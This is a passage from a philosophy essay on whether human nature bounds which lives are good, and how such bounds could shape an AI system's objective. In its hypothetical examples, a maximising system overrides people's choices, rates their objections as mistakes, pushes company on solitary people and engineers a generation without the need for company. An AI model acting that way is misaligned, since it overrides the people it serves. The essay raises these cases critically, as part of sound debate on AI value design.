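Wong (2023), in *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, begins with what he calls moral ambivalence. Suppose a woman turns down a post abroad to stay near her ageing parents, and a colleague thinks she is wasting her talent. Both value family and independence but rank them differently. If the colleague sees that her ranking is reasonable, he may become less sure of his own. Wong compares whole traditions in the same way, since some put relationships and community first and others put personal autonomy and rights first. He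 argues that the best explanation of the hardest moral disagreements includes the absence of a single true morality.

The limits come from what moralities are for. Wong thinks their function is to sustain social cooperation and to help individuals flourish, so a set of rules that did neither would be inadequate even if everyone accepted it. Given what people are like, he argues that an adequate morality must do several things:

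- It must address basic human needs, including physical needs, social needs and the need for knowledge.
- It must include a norm of reciprocity, some fitting return of good for good, because self-interest runs too deep for a society to rely on pure altruism.
- It must support *effective agency*, the ability to set reasonably clear priorities and to act on them with a reasonable chance of success.
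- It must foster close relationships such as those in families, because children depend on their carers to develop this ability.
- It must encourage people with rival moral views to live together peacefully.

These requirements do not settle how to weigh family duty against individual rights. Wong thinks groups settle such questions through the norms they come to accept.

The reviewer doubts that many people feel the ambivalence Wong describes, but finds his central argument powerful without it. Wong argues that facts about human nature greatly restrict what could work as a morality but still leave more than one possibility.

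All of this concerns moralities, which are norms that a group shares, not individual lives. But if an adequate morality must allow people to flourish, then whatever people need to flourish limits which lives are good as well as which moralities are adequate. Effective agency is the easiest of these needs to apply to a single life. If a woman's relatives have made every decision for her until she can no longer form a plan of her own, her life is going badly in that respect, whatever society she lives in.

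Reciprocity carries over less well, because it limits what a society can expect of its members in general and so gives no reason to think that a nun who gives everything away is living badly. The reviewer also questions whether self-interest is as fixed as Wong believes. Mahayana Buddhists hold that everyone can overcome it and become a Bodhisattva, someone who seeks enlightenment for the sake of all beings. A designer does not have to settle this question to leave room for Bodhisattvas, because a society can avoid relying on pure altruism without forbidding anyone to practise it.

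Wong thinks cooperation would break down if individuals made all the moral choices that human nature leaves open, so he gives groups a large say in them. This is plausible for rules about property but much less so for choices about how to live, since a nun and a parent of six can live in the same street without agreeing on which life to lead.

The reviewer imagines a few Confucian families in a mostly individualist society, and asks why the majority's norms should count against their values. Wong can reply that the families also belong to the Confucian tradition, but he must then explain which norms apply to people who belong to several groups. Moderate naturalists can avoid this problem by dropping the relativism. The reviewer notes that a single universal morality can permit either of two actions, and a single standard for good lives could likewise permit both convent life and family life.

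### Human ecology and the human horizon

In *Naturalizing Ethics*, Flanagan, Sarkissian and Wong treat ethics as part of human ecology, the study of what helps people do well in particular natural and social environments. They write that "the ends of creatures constrain what is good for them." The kinds of shelter, play and friendship that humans want differ from those that beavers or dolphins want. People generally like to work, play, learn, talk and make friends, but which games they play and what they expect of a friend depend largely on where they grew up.

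The three philosophers conclude that some ethical knowledge is global but most is local. A planner in a distant capital might know that teenagers in a fishing village need friends and something worthwhile to do, but she would have to ask in the village whether a boat or a choir would help more.

But local approval is not enough to make a practice good. A community can seem healthy while it depends on slavery or sexism, and the damage may take time to show. Flanagan and colleagues want to judge practices by their effects on later generations as well, using evidence from history, anthropology and psychology. When communities interact, each also has some say in what the others do.

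Proponents argue that the relevant aims belong to human beings in general and do not depend on what a particular person happens to want. This is their answer to the possible objection that the view turns ethics into advice on how to get what one wants, which people who want something else can ignore. On this view, a man who has never wanted friends still has a reason to take friendship seriously. A desire theorist would say he has such a reason only if friendship would serve his other desires, or if he would want it were he better informed. But the argument has to allow for exceptions, because a few people live well with very little company.

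Isaiah Berlin's common human horizon is a looser limit. It includes any value that a person can recognise as human, even in a remote culture. Berlin imagined meeting people who worship trees. He thought he could understand them if they believed that trees were divine or symbols of fertility, but not if their only reason was that trees are made of wood.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Isaiah Berlin*, Berlin believed that human nature fixes only a few of our concepts and categories, those that depend on how human minds are able to work. Many others are products of culture or theory, which people can change. A way of life can also be intelligible without being good. A historian may understand a warlord's love of glory and still think he lived badly. A designer who wanted to rule out hunger or isolation would therefore need narrower limits than Berlin's.

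### Capabilities and natural goodness

Nussbaum's limits are narrower, and she states them in a form governments could use. In *Women and Human Development*, she lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason, affiliation with other people, play, and control over one's environment. She argues that governments should bring every citizen up to a threshold in each, and that more opportunities to play do not make up for falling below the threshold for health.

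A capability is a real opportunity, which a person may decline. Someone who fasts may eat as little as someone who is starving, but has the option to eat. The lorry driver with no religion saw his score collapse under the geometric mean because he did not practise a faith, but on Nussbaum's approach he needs only the freedom to practise one. The nun needs the freedom to leave her convent, but she does not have to use it. Because people choose which opportunities to use, two people with all ten capabilities can live very differently.

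Nussbaum relies less on science than Wong does. She offers her list as one that people with different religions and philosophies could accept for political purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites her for the view that the characteristic form of human life is an ethical idea and not a biological one.

Philippa Foot, whose approach Lott follows, compares human beings more directly with other living things. An oak without deep, sturdy roots is defective in that respect, and so is a wolf that hunts alone, because wolves live by hunting in packs. These judgements depend on how a species characteristically lives, not on what most of its members are like. In this sense human beings have 32 teeth, although most people have fewer. Foot makes the same kind of judgement when she criticises people who lack justice.

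Rosalind Hursthouse, another philosopher in this tradition, describes human life in terms of four ends: staying alive, having offspring, enjoying life without pain in the way typical of the species, and keeping the group working well. Other animals pursue such ends by instinct, but people can think about and choose how to pursue them. For Hursthouse, a flourishing person pursues the four ends in accordance with reason.

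If we applied the four ends to each life as a checklist, we would have to count a nun's celibacy as a defect. The emphasis on reason allows a milder reading. A nun may have good reason to serve the group in other ways, and a community can continue without every member having children. On this reading, natural goodness is a form of moderate naturalism, because people can be just, brave and sensible in many kinds of life. The checklist is closer to strong naturalism, and a system that followed it would have a reason to discourage young women from becoming nuns. The drawback of the milder reading is that it relies on judgements about what is reasonable, which biology alone does not supply.

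### The argument for limits

Years of involuntary solitary confinement are bad for a prisoner in any country. A relativist who thinks only a society's standards can make such confinement bad has trouble explaining this, because the harm occurs whether or not anyone disapproves. The women Nussbaum met in Andhra Pradesh did not consider themselves malnourished, but the lack of food was still harming them.

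A strong naturalist can explain these cases, but finds it harder to explain why the nun and the parent of six both seem to live well. If human nature fixed one best kind of life, at least one of them would fall short of it. Moderate naturalists can explain the bad lives and the variety of good ones with the same facts. People share certain needs, and there are many ways to meet most of them. For example, a small child needs someone who will look after it reliably for years. A mother, a grandfather or a household of aunts can do this, but a succession of strangers who each stay for a day cannot.

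This explanation is the best argument for moderate naturalism. It also means research can help find the limits. Flanagan and colleagues point out that moral philosophers have always made claims about human psychology, and that researchers can test nearly all of them. David Hume claimed that amid great abundance people would become so benevolent that nobody would have thought of justice. Another traditional claim is that a person who really has one virtue has all the others. A theorist who based a limit on either claim would have to reconsider it if the evidence contradicted the claim. People who live under the limits could therefore challenge them, which the designers of a fixed theory of wellbeing do not allow.

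Desire theorists can explain many of the same cases, because nearly everyone wants food and company. The two views differ most clearly about people who have learned not to want what they need. Naturalists can better explain the case of the women in Andhra Pradesh, since they can count the women's hunger as a harm without first working out what the women would want if they were better informed. But a contented hermit is harder for naturalists to explain than for desire theorists, unless naturalists allow that some people need less company than others.

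The argument also shows that there are limits more clearly than it shows where they are. In writing about distributive justice, Thomas Nagel gave considerable importance to people's acquisitive motives. Wong, according to his reviewer, suggests that this emphasis reflects an American cultural bias and distorts what human nature makes possible. If careful philosophers can disagree about something so basic, designers should include only the best-supported needs and describe them in general terms. For example, requiring that people have company would be safer than requiring that they have a spouse.

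### Bounds as a constraint on an AI system

In the notation of the original objective, designers could restrict the system to the set of options that keep everyone within the bounds:

$$A_B = \{a \in A : \ell_i(a) \in B \ \text{for every person } i\}$$

The bounds constrain the system's choices and add nothing to anyone's score. If no option keeps everyone within them, the designers need a further rule, such as bringing as many people within the bounds as possible.

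The two goods from the earlier example show what the constraint adds. Suppose a state chess academy trains a young man for sixteen hours a day and prevents him from seeing his family or making friends. His life, E, scores 10 for achievement and 1 for attachment. With a weight of 0.6 on achievement, E totals 6.4 and the chemist's life totals 6.0, so a system maximising with that weight would choose E. A system that followed Sen and rejected only dominated options would also keep E, because no other life beats it at every acceptable weight.

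If the designers require at least 2 points of attachment, they rule out E at every weight. This does not rule out the mediocre life C, which has 4 points of each good, because the bounds exclude only lives that are bad for anyone. The system can still reject C because it is worse than both A and B. Together, the two rules leave the chemist's life and the family man's life, without ranking one above the other.

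This simple threshold would also rule out a hermit who chose to live alone. To avoid that, the designers could follow Nussbaum and apply the threshold to the opportunity to have close relationships. The hermit has that opportunity, but the young man in the chess academy does not.

An AI system that only gives advice could also use bounds. If a young woman told a language model that she wanted to enter a convent, the model would treat convent life as one of many good lives and help her think it through. If she mentioned that the sisters went hungry or that nobody could leave, it would raise a concern, as it would about a commune or a boarding school with the same conditions.

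Laukkonen and colleagues argue that human wellbeing "cannot be treated as fixed or universal". They want AI systems to track users' changing needs and values. Moderate naturalists can agree that a woman needs different help at 25 and at 80, and that her values may change in between. The two sides disagree only about whether anything is universal, and even this disagreement is small if the bounds contain little more than food, company and some control over one's own life. A designer could let the system update its understanding of each person every day, but change the bounds only rarely and after public discussion.

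### Two naturalist proposals for AI

*AI Ethics with Aristotle*, an Oxford white paper (Ober and Tasioulas, 2024), bases an account of AI ethics on human nature. Ober and Tasioulas describe people as social, rational and communicative animals who flourish by exercising these capacities. Their account of human nature draws on history, art and religion as well as biology, and they expect to revise it as they learn from people of other times and places.

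Ober and Tasioulas deny that wellbeing reduces to "one master value that is to be optimised", and think that many ethical questions have "a bounded range of equally acceptable answers". A judge sentencing a criminal, for instance, may balance mercy, retribution and deterrence in more than one acceptable way. People can use reason to exclude the bad answers, but must then choose among the rest. Individuals and communities will choose differently, and their choices help form their characters and traditions. Ober and Tasioulas also reject Aristotle's own preference for contemplation, because it neglects the variety of goods that his theory recognises.

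This is moderate naturalism, though they don't use the term, and some of their limits are stricter than others. They argue that human flourishing requires a democratic community with liberal freedoms. They also oppose attempts to escape human nature by uploading minds to computers or moving into virtual reality, which they regard as an impoverished form of life or at least a step with unknown consequences. Before ruling out virtual reality, a moderate naturalist with a shorter list of needs might ask whether people there still had real friends and worthwhile things to do.

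Ober and Tasioulas would probably distrust the constrained planner described above. They think wise judgement cannot be reduced to rules, because even the best rules lead to bad results in circumstances nobody foresaw. They would rather have AI systems serve as "intelligent tools" that help people exercise their own abilities. On this approach, an understanding of human nature would guide the people who build, use and regulate AI, and no machine would choose how everybody lives.

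A more ambitious argument, from the natural law tradition associated with Thomas Aquinas, is that developers should align AI with facts about human flourishing, because neither people's preferences nor the rules they choose are an adequate foundation. Preferences change, conflict and sometimes harm the people who have them. Asking what people would want under better conditions does not solve the problem, because someone must first say which conditions are better, as Hawkins found with self-esteem.

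Natural law theorists look for a standard that does not depend on anyone's choice. A four-sided drawing of a triangle is wrong because of what a triangle is, and a heart that does not pump blood is defective because of what a heart does. In the same way, health, social bonds, meaningful work, self-direction and opportunities to learn are good for people because of what people are. Medicine, psychology and history can help us discover these goods. An AI system would then act on its understanding of these goods, as it does on its knowledge of other facts, without maximising a ranked list of them.

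Natural law theorists can accept that differences in temperament and ability are part of human nature. To that extent the proposal is compatible with moderate naturalism. It is closer to strong naturalism in how much authority it gives to facts about flourishing, because those facts can show that what people want is mistaken. Ober and Tasioulas expect reason to leave people a choice among acceptable answers. A natural law theorist who wanted to be as moderate would have to say which questions the facts about flourishing leave open.

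The comparison with the heart does not help with this. Even a part of the body can have several functions, as bones support the body and produce blood cells. A whole person has far more ways of doing well. Nobody can tell from human biology whether a particular woman should become a nun or have six children. If a system assumed that nature always supplied one answer, it would exclude good lives from its ranking and treat people's objections as further evidence that they were mistaken.

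Supporters of the natural law approach also hope that an objective standard would make an AI system harder for a powerful group to capture, because nobody can change the facts about human flourishing by decree. But the system would have to rely on an account of those facts that people wrote or trained it to form, and those people could get the account wrong or twist it for their own purposes. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery by claiming that some people were slaves by nature. Ober and Tasioulas adopt his general approach but treat this claim as a warning.

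## Whether the bounds protect plurality

Designers who agree that human nature sets bounds on which lives can be good still have to decide what their system should do within those bounds. It could keep everyone within them and then maximise wellbeing as one fixed theory defines it (*bounded maximising*). It could enforce the bounds and let people choose among the lives that remain (*bounded choice*). Or it could bring everyone up to a threshold on each universal need and maximise nothing beyond that (*threshold provision*). All three rule out the chess academy that kept a young man from his family, but they treat ordinary good lives very differently.

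### Three designs and four lives

The chemist's life, A, has 8 points of achievement and 3 of attachment. The family man's life, B, has 3 and 8. The mediocre life, C, has 4 of each, and the academy life, E, has 10 and 1. Suppose the bounds require at least 2 points of each good, and the designers set the weight on achievement at 0.51.

A bounded maximiser rejects E, then gives everyone A, because A scores 5.55 and B scores 5.45. Nobody lives B, even though it is well within the bounds. Bounds change what a maximiser does only if the option with the highest score lies outside them.

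A maximiser also tends to end up at the edge of its bounds. In A, B and E, the two scores add up to 11. Suppose people could live any mixture with that total. At a weight of 0.51, each point moved from attachment to achievement raises the score by 0.02, so the system keeps moving points until attachment falls to 2, the least that the designers decided anyone should have. Everyone then has 9 points of achievement and 2 of attachment.

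The designers might try to prevent this by adding choice to the list of needs, as Nussbaum's capabilities and Wong's effective agency suggest. A system that assigned A to everyone would then violate the bounds. But it could comply by offering people a choice between A and C. Nearly everyone would choose A, and B would still disappear. To save B, the designers would have to require that lives like B stay available, which is most of what bounded choice requires.

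Suppose that, under bounded choice, 45 of 100 people choose A, 45 choose B and 10 choose C. With equal weights, their total score is 535. It would be 550 if the ten people in C moved to A or B. The system may tell them that C scores lower at every acceptable weight, but it may not move them, so the designers give up those 15 points. They also give up the formula for deciding how to spend public money. People can choose hill farming only if there is a road and a school, and an instruction to let people choose does not settle who pays for them.

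Threshold provision gives up more. With a threshold of 3 for each good, A, B and C all pass, but so does a life with exactly 3 of each, which is worse than any of them. Once everyone has at least 3 of each good, the system has no reason to offer people anything better, even if doing so required no extra resources.

Stopping at a threshold doesn't guarantee variety either. A system that has to pick a plan could give everyone the same 3-and-3 life, much as the caterer served a whole city beans and flour. Thresholds protect plurality only if people control the money and time left over, so threshold provision must be combined with bounded choice.

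Shortages raise a further problem, because facts about human needs show what people lack but not how to divide resources when there isn't enough for everyone. Suppose a health service has 60 units to spend. Twenty people need 3 units each to reach the threshold for health, and two people with severe disabilities need 30 units each. A system told to bring as many people as possible up to the threshold would treat the twenty and leave the two with nothing. If it instead helped the people furthest below the threshold first, the two would get all 60 units.

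Designers must also decide whether a large enough benefit can justify pushing someone outside the bounds. Gabriel discusses scapegoating an innocent person for the benefit of everyone else. *Alignment to What?*, an essay that defends a natural law approach to AI, replies that using an innocent person as a mere means goes against that person's good, so we should rule it out before weighing anything.

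An objective works this way only if the bounds limit which options the system may consider. If the designers instead subtract 100 points for each person who falls outside the bounds, the system is still an ordinary maximiser with a slightly different formula. A plan that ruins one person's life and gives 2,000 others an extra 0.1 points each would come out well ahead, because the others gain 200 points in total.

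### Thin and thick bounds

So far the designers have known where to put the bounds. The example leaves them little room for error:

| Minimum for each good | Lives within the bounds | Life a maximiser gives everyone (weight 0.51) |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C, E | E |
| 2 | A, B, C | A |
| 3.5 | C | C |
| 5 | None | None |

A minimum of 3.5 excludes the chemist for having too little attachment and the family man for having too little achievement. Only C remains, so even bounded choice must select it, although it is worse than both of them at every acceptable weight.

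*Thin bounds* cover what almost nobody can do without, such as food, safety and some company. *Thick bounds* add goods such as friendship, family life and play. In *Neo-Naturalism and its Pitfalls* (1983), the philosopher John Cottingham explains why naturalists are drawn towards thick bounds. If he merely wants caviar on toast, a friend may reasonably refuse to help, but if he has taken a rare poison and caviar is the only antidote, he needs it and the friend ought to help.

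A need in this sense is always a need for some purpose. The clearest needs are those for survival, but a theory of the good life based only on food, water and air would include very little. Naturalists therefore add what people need to be happy or fulfilled, which is much harder to agree on.

Thin bounds permit the lives of the nun, the lorry driver and the hill farmer. They also permit a society of 100 explorers and nobody else, because the explorers are fed, safe and in company. A maximiser could therefore stay within thin bounds and still produce a society where everyone lives the same kind of life.

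Thick bounds give a system more guidance, but they threaten people who live well without something that most people need. Requiring friendship threatens hermits, and requiring family life threatens celibate contemplatives. Some disabled and neurodivergent people are at risk too. For example, an autistic man might share a flat with his brother, spend most evenings on his model railway and find parties painful. A system that counted friendships would rate his social life a failure, and might keep trying to introduce him to people.

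A woman with a profound intellectual disability may enjoy music, swimming and the people who look after her, but never reach a threshold for planning her own life, however much help she gets. A system that stops only when everyone has reached every threshold would never stop trying to fix her.

One current proposal would build a thick account of human needs into AI products. In *Flourishing Considerations for AI*, VanderWeele and Teubner (2026) suggest training language models to direct people towards happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security, which they describe as "nearly universally valued". Models would more often send users back to friends, teachers or priests, and products would prompt users at set times to consider whether they would be better off doing something else. VanderWeele and Teubner also want developers to stop making most or all companion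 chatbots, because they think these chatbots probably weaken people's ability to form relationships face to face.

Much of this is sensible. A lonely teenager may well need a friend more than a chatbot, and one cited study found that 72 per cent of American teenagers had tried an AI companion. But a user can ignore a suggestion to call a friend, whereas ending companion chatbots removes the option for everyone, including people who cannot leave the house or who find human company exhausting.

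VanderWeele and Teubner also think that AI that helps autistic children to have "more normal social interactions" may be beneficial, as long as it leads the children back to other people. A list of nearly universal goods cannot show whether more normal interactions would be better for a particular child.

### Whether a system can keep the exceptions

Naturalists can reply that claims about a species, like Foot's claims about wolves and oaks, allow for exceptions. It could be true that human beings need friends, although a few people do well without any.

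This reply supports the claim about the species better than it supports the exceptions. Foot relies on the philosopher Michael Thompson's account of such claims. Moosavi explains in *Neo-Aristotelian naturalism as ethical naturalism* that, on this account, a bobcat that has lost a leg is defective no matter how many other bobcats have lost one too. A nun's celibacy could then count as a defect again, as it did when Hursthouse's four ends were used as a checklist.

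Foot narrows the range of defects by counting only features that have a function in the life of the species. A peacock without a bright tail is defective because the tail attracts mates, but a blue tit without a blue patch on its head is merely unusual. Perhaps hermits are merely unusual too, but a naturalist would have to show that a life without company lacks nothing that has a function.

Hursthouse's emphasis on reason, which helped to defend the nun's life as a good one, can help to defend the hermit's too, but it is much less help in defending the life of the woman with a profound intellectual disability. A naturalist can rightly add that a defect in one respect need not make a whole life bad, since someone who has lost a leg can live very well. But then a system can't use a list of defects to decide which lives to rule out.

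Even a theory that allows exceptions has to be turned into a rule that a machine can apply. Suppose that, out of 10,000 people, 9,900 would gain 2 points of wellbeing from regular company and 100 would lose 2 points. The system's test for a solitary temperament is right for 95 per cent of each group, so it picks out 95 of the 100 solitary people and 495 of the others. Only 16 per cent of these 590 people are better off alone, and on average the 590 would gain about 1.4 points from company.

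A system maximising expected wellbeing therefore sends visitors to all of them. Its designers allowed for exceptions and gave it a good test, but it overrides every exception. Asking people what they want would give it better evidence, but it would still overrule anyone whose answer it rated as probably mistaken.

Bounded choice avoids this calculation. If the bounds require only that everyone has the opportunity for company, the system can keep the village hall open without finding out who the hermits are. But opportunities are not enough for people who cannot choose whether to use them, such as babies and some people with severe dementia. Somebody has to judge what would be good for each of them, and a list of human needs can only be a starting point.

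### Evidence from 22 countries

Designers might hope to settle the list by finding out what goes with a good life everywhere. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports the first wave of a survey of 202,898 people in 22 countries, which together contain nearly half of the world's population. Participants answered twelve questions on a scale from 0 to 10, two for each of the six areas that VanderWeele and Teubner use. Each participant's flourishing score is the average of the twelve answers.

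Country averages ran from 5.89 in Japan to 8.10 in Indonesia. Some differences between groups of people appeared almost everywhere, but their size varied a great deal:

| Groups compared | Average difference | Variation between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Employees and unemployed people | 0.69 | 1.50 in the United States, 0.09 in Kenya |
| Married and divorced people | 0.49 | 0.92 in Israel, 0.10 in Argentina |
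| Married and never-married people | 0.42 | Reversed in India (−0.39) and Tanzania (−0.35) |
| People who attend religious services more than weekly and people who never attend | 0.81 | 2.33 in Hong Kong, 0.15 in India |

Adults who reported abuse in childhood scored about 0.34 points lower than others, after allowing for the other childhood circumstances in the survey. Abuse was associated with lower scores in every country where people were asked about it. This supports a bound against abuse, which hardly anyone would dispute. Single people scored higher than married people in two very different countries, which suggests that designers should not include a spouse among the universal needs.

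Religious attendance has the largest average difference in the table. A designer who chose the goods on the list by the size of these differences would make religious attendance a requirement before making marriage one, and the lorry driver with no faith would fall outside the bounds. VanderWeele and colleagues think the result is a reason to pay more attention to spiritual routes to wellbeing. They do not claim that everyone needs to attend services, and their figures could not show that everyone does.

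A correlation can appear in every country without holding for every person. Suppose that in each of the 22 countries, 90 people out of 100 gain a point from weekly company and the other 10 lose a point. The average gain is then 0.8 points in every country, although a tenth of the people are worse off.

Real groups overlap even more than this. If scores among married and never-married people each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, which is typical of the countries in the study, and the averages differ by 0.42, then the never-married person would have the higher score in about 42 out of 100 random pairings of a married and a never-married person.

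The gap may also arise because people who are already doing well find it easier to marry. VanderWeele and colleagues call their comparisons between adult groups purely descriptive. Some real needs also hardly show up in surveys. Everyone who answers one has air to breathe, so air cannot explain why one person scores higher than another.

Zambelli, Tse and colleagues (2025), in *The psychometric network of individual flourishing across nationally representative samples*, used the same data to examine whether the parts of flourishing are linked in the same way across countries. For each of the 66 possible pairs of the twelve questions, they estimated how closely the two answers were linked after allowing for the other ten. Across all the countries, 51 of the 66 links were positive and statistically significant.

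But a model that gave each country its own pattern of links between questions fitted the data better than one that gave every country the same pattern. The average correlation between questions was 0.22 in Egypt and 0.67 in Hong Kong. Apart from their links to other questions, mental health and happiness were clearly linked in Australia (0.36) but not in Nigeria. Zambelli and colleagues therefore warn against using the same policies to promote flourishing everywhere.

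The positive links don't refute Berlin's claim that great goods conflict. Secure, healthy people may have more of every good than others and still have to choose between an evening in the laboratory and one at home. The links are also a poor guide to which needs matter most. Worry about safety, food or housing had a separate link of only 0.04 with life satisfaction, but any sensible designer would still include food on the list.

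VanderWeele and colleagues caution that translation, the season and the way people use a ten-point scale may affect the measured differences between countries. They chose the countries partly for convenience, and none is low-income. Mainland China joined only in the second wave. In a separate Gallup survey, people in these 22 countries rated their lives at 5.91 on average, compared with 5.60 across 142 countries, so the sample probably leaves out many of the places where life is hardest.

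People may also understand the same question differently. A modest person might hesitate to claim that they always act to promote good in all circumstances, as one item puts it. *Validating the Korean versions of the flourish index* calls for interviews about how people in different cultures interpret each item, and for questions about character that fit Korean life better.

The Korean researchers also found that the index was most informative about people with low levels of flourishing and less informative about those with very high levels. If the same is true elsewhere, measures of this kind suit threshold provision better than maximising, because a threshold provider needs to know who is doing badly, while a maximiser may choose between two excellent lives whose scores differ by a tenth of a point.

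### Choosing which facts count

Designers still could not tell from better surveys which facts about human beings should become bounds. People raise children and comfort one another, but they also bully, gamble and go to war. In *Beast and Man* (1978), the philosopher Mary Midgley argued that we can and must reason from facts about human wants and needs to conclusions about what is good. Cottingham argued against her in his 1983 article.

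Cottingham presents naturalists with a dilemma. In a weak sense, everything people do is natural, so calling something natural gives no reason to prefer raising children to tormenting them. The Marquis de Sade relied on this sense when he defended his sexual tastes by saying that nature varies people's desires as it varies their faces. In a strong sense, calling something natural recommends it, but this already contains the judgement that naturalists were supposed to derive from the facts.

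Midgley accepts the strong sense but denies that it is arbitrary. For her, playing with one's children is natural because it fills a need that nothing else could easily fill. She compares one-sided lives to beech trees trimmed into a hedge, which may survive a gale better than full-grown trees but never develop fully. A nun gives up some goods to gain others, and Midgley treats whether the exchange is worthwhile as a factual question about how human nature responds to it.

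Cottingham answers that a beech will reach its full size unless something goes wrong, but that people have no such natural end-state. He describes someone who sacrifices family, friends and fortune to work for years in a dingy laboratory. Whether people call this devotion or fanaticism depends on whether they think the science was worth it, and more facts about the scientist's psychology would not settle the matter. The burden also varies from person to person, since convent discipline is a terrible sacrifice for some women and a welcome escape for others. The same dispute would arise over the chemist in life A if designers had to decide whether 3 points of attachment were enough.

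This is a strong argument against deriving thick bounds from human nature, but a weaker one against thin bounds. Cottingham himself accepts that what someone needs is good for them, and he treats the need for food, water and air as beyond dispute. He also points out that a man close to starvation may achieve nirvana, which is a reason to allow fasting, though nobody would take it as a reason to stop supplying food.

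His article also contains a point that helps the naturalist. A navy may study the tides because it wants to rule the seas, but the time of high tide on a certain beach is still a plain fact. Similarly, it can be a fact that small children do badly without steady care, although adding such care to the bounds is a value judgement. We can therefore use evidence to correct a list of bounds, although evidence alone can't determine what belongs on it.

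Neo-Aristotelians such as Foot and Hursthouse reply instead that they never promised to start from value-free facts. As Moosavi explains, calling an oak defective is already an evaluation, but nobody concludes that oak trees are outside nature. Neo-Aristotelians also hold that we know the human form of life partly from within, by living it and interpreting ourselves, and that science therefore cannot tell us everything about flourishing.

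This answers the charge that they derive values from neutral facts. But a Benedictine monk and a secular engineer may interpret human life differently, and the system will act on whichever interpretation its designers gave it. Relying on evolutionary biology instead could be worse. Critics whom Moosavi discusses argue that it would define the virtues as whatever traits promote survival and reproduction.

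Bernard Williams had another reason for doubt. He thought that basing ethics on human nature was "not very likely to succeed", because societies differ so much and the forms of human excellence do not fit into one harmonious whole. Cottingham, in *The Good Life and the "Radical Contingency of the Ethical"* (2008), is more sympathetic to the idea of a common human nature than he was in 1983. He replies that nobody supposes everyone should have the excellences of a brain surgeon, and that many varieties of rose can flourish and still be recognisably roses, although some fail because they are prone to disease.

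This is a good reply for moderate naturalism, because Williams's objection counts mainly against prescribing a single pattern of life for everyone. But the common needs Cottingham then lists include personal relationships and family loyalty as well as physical security, and the hermits and celibates he used against Midgley might not fit that list. Even a philosopher who knows the counterexamples can easily set bounds that are too restrictive.

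### When technology changes human nature

Human biology has changed very little over thousands of years, so, as Cottingham points out, Aristotle's contemporaries had the same basic needs as people today. Designers need not worry that evolution will soon make their bounds out of date, but deliberate change could be much faster. In 1983, Cottingham described a future genetic engineer who would not have to take any particular set of human wants and needs as given.

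A maximiser bounded by human nature could have a reason to change that nature. Suppose it takes 2 units of resources to keep one person fed and safe, and another 3 to meet their need for company. With 100 units, the system can keep 20 people within the bounds. If it could create a generation that did not need company, it could support 50. On a theory that adds up wellbeing, 50 slightly duller lives may well have a higher total than 20 richer ones. The bounds do not prevent this, because nobody in the new generation lacks anything they need.

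The designers could tie the bounds to the needs that people have today. The system would then have to provide company for the new generation too, and removing their need for it would not reduce what the system had to provide. But fixed bounds could be wrong for people who had changed for good reasons. If a safe treatment let people thrive on four hours of sleep, a system that required seven would make them sleep longer than they needed. Requiring only that everyone have the *chance* to sleep for seven hours would avoid that particular mistake.

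Fixed bounds can also make a society too cautious. Midgley dismissed space travel because we do not live in the sky and would die there. Cottingham objects that our remote ancestors would never have left the oceans if they had followed the same advice.

He does offer naturalists a partial defence. One generation may redesign the next, but no individual can redesign herself, so each person still starts with desires and needs that she did not choose. A naturalist can therefore say what would be good for the members of any generation once they exist. But that does not settle which generation to create, because people who need company and people who don't can both do well in lives that suit their needs.

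Bounded choice does not remove the problem, because parents might make the same change themselves. If most couples chose embryos with the same easy temperament, other temperaments could disappear even though nobody was forced. To prevent this, designers would need a separate rule about changing human nature, such as allowing changes only after public debate and in reversible steps.

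## Leaving the choice of a good life to people

Under bounded choice, ten people out of 100 chose the mediocre life C, and the total score was 15 points lower than it could have been. Designers need a reason to accept that loss, and one possible reason is that a system cannot predict which life will suit each person. Another is that people who reasonably disagree about the good life owe one another terms that all of them can accept. On that view, the system should leave the choice to people even if it can predict which life will suit them.

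### Mill's experiments in living

In *Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well Being*, a chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people should be free to live in different ways because human beings are fallible and most of their truths are only half-truths. He thought this made it useful to have both different opinions and "different experiments of living", which should be open to anyone who thought fit to try them and did not injure others.

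The argument depends on evidence that nobody can get just by thinking. A woman may read about convents for years without knowing how she will feel about getting up at five to pray in her third winter in one. If she tries it and leaves, she and her friends have learned something.

Suppose a system correctly estimates that town life is worth 8 points to each of 100 people, and that life on a canal boat is worth 5.8 on average. Boat life is worth 10 points to 30 of them and 4 to the other 70, but nobody can tell beforehand who is who. A system that had to assign lives at the start would put everyone in the town, for a total of 800. If everyone instead spent the first of fifty adult years on a boat and then chose, the total would be about 854, because the 30 would stay on boats and the 70 would move to town after only one year.

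A maximiser can reply that this is a reason to run experiments, which it could do itself. For example, it could put everyone on a boat for a year, record who thrived, and assign lives accordingly. Mill's wording allows this reply. He calls diversity a good only until people are much better at recognising all sides of the truth, so his argument would no longer hold if a system became that capable.

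Mill's defenders have a stronger argument against maximising a fixed theory than against maximising in general. A system can use trials to find which lives score highest under its theory, but not whether the theory is right. Suppose the theory counts only pleasure, and a woman who has lived both inside and outside a convent reports that convent life was less pleasurable but better. The system would give the convent a low score, while people free to revise the theory could treat her report as evidence against it.

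Designers could let people revise the theory every ten years and have the system maximise the latest version. That would meet the objection only if the system left enough variety for people to learn from. A system that had already turned everyone into explorers would have removed the contemplatives, who were most likely to notice what the theory had left out.

Laukkonen and colleagues similarly argue that any framework that treats the human good as settled will quickly become oppressive, because individuals often misjudge what will make them better off, cultures revise their values, and the science of wellbeing is still developing. They want AI models to show users the uncertainties and trade-offs.

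Even if people often misjudge their own good, one reason to leave the choice to them is that individual mistakes are easier to find and correct. A man who picks the wrong trade can compare himself with neighbours in other trades, and often he can leave. When a system makes the same mistake for everybody, there are no such neighbours to compare with. This reason is weaker for choices that people cannot reverse. A couple cannot try out having six children, so they have to rely on what they learn from other parents, who may not be much like them.

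### The argument from legitimacy

Even if a system knew which life would go best for each person, some people who had thought carefully would still disagree with it. John Rawls called this kind of disagreement the fact of reasonable pluralism. Gabriel applies the idea to AI, arguing that even someone who had found the true morality probably couldn't persuade everyone else by evidence and reason alone. Building a system on one moral doctrine would therefore impose it on people who reject it, and with a powerful technology this could become a form of domination.

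This argument does not weaken as knowledge improves, and it does not require all lives to be equally good. A Benedictine nun may think her neighbour wastes his Sundays and still agree that neither should decide how the other spends their time.

Gabriel comes to the argument after considering six things that designers could align an AI system with:

| Target | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
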